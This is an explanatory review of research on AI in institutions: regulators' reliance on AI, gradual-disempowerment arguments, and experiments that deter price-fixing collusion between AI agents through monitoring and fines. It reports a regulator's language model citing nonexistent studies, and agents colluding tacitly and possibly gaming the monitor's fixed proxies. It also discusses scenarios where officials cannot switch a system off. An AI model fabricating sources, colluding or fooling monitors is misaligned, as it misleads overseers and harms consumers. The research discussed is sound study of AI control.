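Appeals also become harder when AI makes the decisions. Today, a bank that disputes a decision can ask the human supervisor for the reasoning and compare it with the agency's written guidelines. With an AI system, there may be no separate guidelines to compare, and the system may be unable to explain why its decision was lawful. Keeping a person in charge may not help for long. After the system has been right many times, officials will find it hard to reject its advice, especially if it offers them one sensible option and one disastrous one. Eventually they may be unable to switch it off because nobody else can do the work.

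Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that authorities use AI systems different from those used by the firms they supervise, consult several suppliers on important questions and test the systems on mock crises. When the systems disagree, somebody still has to decide, so the agency needs to keep staff who could do the job without the systems.

This work is conceptual and dates from a time when most authorities used AI only for routine forecasting and basic analysis. Regulators have since gone further. In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration gave its staff a language model called Elsa to help them review clinical protocols and choose sites to inspect. The next month CNN reported that, according to current and former officials, Elsa sometimes cited studies that did not exist. The agency said that using Elsa was voluntary. Staff save less time than they hoped if they check every citation,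 but if they stop checking, they let the software make part of the decision.

### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

People control governments and companies partly through votes and purchases. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that these institutions also serve people because they need people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders. AI could remove that need, and the pressure it creates to serve people, even if no AI system disobeyed anyone.

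If a government could spend $10 billion on schools and later collect an extra $15 billion in tax from better-paid workers, it would spend the money even if it cared nothing for children. If AI did most of the work and schooling added only $2 billion in tax, the schools would depend entirely on voters insisting on them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and so have less need to listen to them. They add that losses in one area worsen losses in others. For instance, companies that no longer need many workers could use their wealth to obtain laws that favour them further. At the end of this process, people could no longer influence what happens to them and might not be able to secure even the means to live.

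One objection is that people would still have the vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a form of corporation for AI agents, says that people will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI, and suggests spreading the gains through something like a universal basic income. Democracies already spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work, and Norway remained a stable democracy after it found oil.

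Defenders of the argument could answer that a pensioner's vote counts because soldiers, judges and officials would refuse an order to ignore an election, and that AI may take over some of their work. A basic income would also make people depend on the government while the government depended less on them. Norway's experience suggests that strong institutions can survive this if they are in place first, but its government still needed Norwegians to run the country.

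*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the narrower objection that people can depend on AI without losing control to it, and that the loss is permanent only if they also lose every realistic way of regaining influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 give little reason to doubt that assumption, since they lasted weeks.

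The step from weaker pressure to a permanent loss of control is the least certain part of the argument, because it has only partial historical parallels. For regulation, it is enough to claim that written rules are only part of the reason institutions behave well. In 2023 OpenAI's staff forced its board to reverse a decision by threatening to leave, and the threat worked because the company could not run without them. Inspectors who refuse to sign a report and employees who disclose a danger have power for the same reason. A legislature that lets software replace these workers would lose a safeguard that is not written into any statute, so it should decide which of their jobs have to stay with people.

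### Governing AI agents through institutions

Some researchers now reverse the comparison and try to control AI agents with laws, monitors and fines. Pierucci and colleagues argue that training cannot guarantee good behaviour once agents pursue goals of their own or interact with each other. They therefore propose published rules and penalties that make compliance the agents' best choice.

A companion experiment, also titled *Institutional AI*, tested this on price-fixing. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had two AI agents run competing firms that made the same two products. In each round the agents chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as output rose. Agents in this game often collude without communicating, by each taking over one product. The researchers ran each of three conditions 90 times. In the first, the agents had no restrictions. In the second,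 their instructions banned collusion. In the third, a simple program monitored the firms' output and penalized offenders with warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profits, then suspension. Firms could return to good standing by behaving well.

| | No restrictions | Written ban | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
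| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The ban alone made no reliable difference to collusion, and GPT-5 Mini pairs colluded more with the ban than without it. Penalties reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. This took 427 fines and 303 warnings, with at least one warning or penalty in 81 of the 90 runs.

The program monitored two proxies for collusion, how far each firm specialised and how concentrated each market was, and the researchers used the same two to score the outcome. The agents may therefore have learned to avoid the patterns the program monitored rather than to compete. Profits fell by about 16%, which suggests that some of the change was real, but the fines explain part of that fall. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game the fixed thresholds.

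Detection was also unusually easy because every firm's output was public. If detection were less likely, the penalties would have to be larger, as with employers that avoid audits.

Other work also finds that agents respond to enforcement more than to words. *AgentCity* (2026) recounts Elinor Ostrom's experiments with people who shared a resource. They achieved 37% of the possible benefit when they could not talk, and 97% to 100% when they could talk repeatedly and penalise each other. Dante (2025) repeated the experiment with five AI agents, which reached 100% with agreements and penalties but failed when they could only talk. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) changed only the rules for groups of agents, and concludes that the rules as well as the models affect how safely the agents behave.

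An institution that controls one AI model may not control the next. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) observes that researchers have long claimed that institutional guarantees hold whatever happens inside the agents, but have mostly built this claim into their designs instead of testing it. It cites a simulation of a shared resource in which results collapsed when weaker models took part. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) draws seven principles from human institutions and proposes to test each one, because they may not work on AI.

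Outside a simulation, fines and suspensions also deter AI agents less reliably than they deter people, who want to keep their money and reputation. An AI agent avoids a fine only if the money matters to its goal, and an operator can replace a suspended agent with an identical copy under another name. Penalties for agents therefore still need a person or company behind each agent that has to pay.
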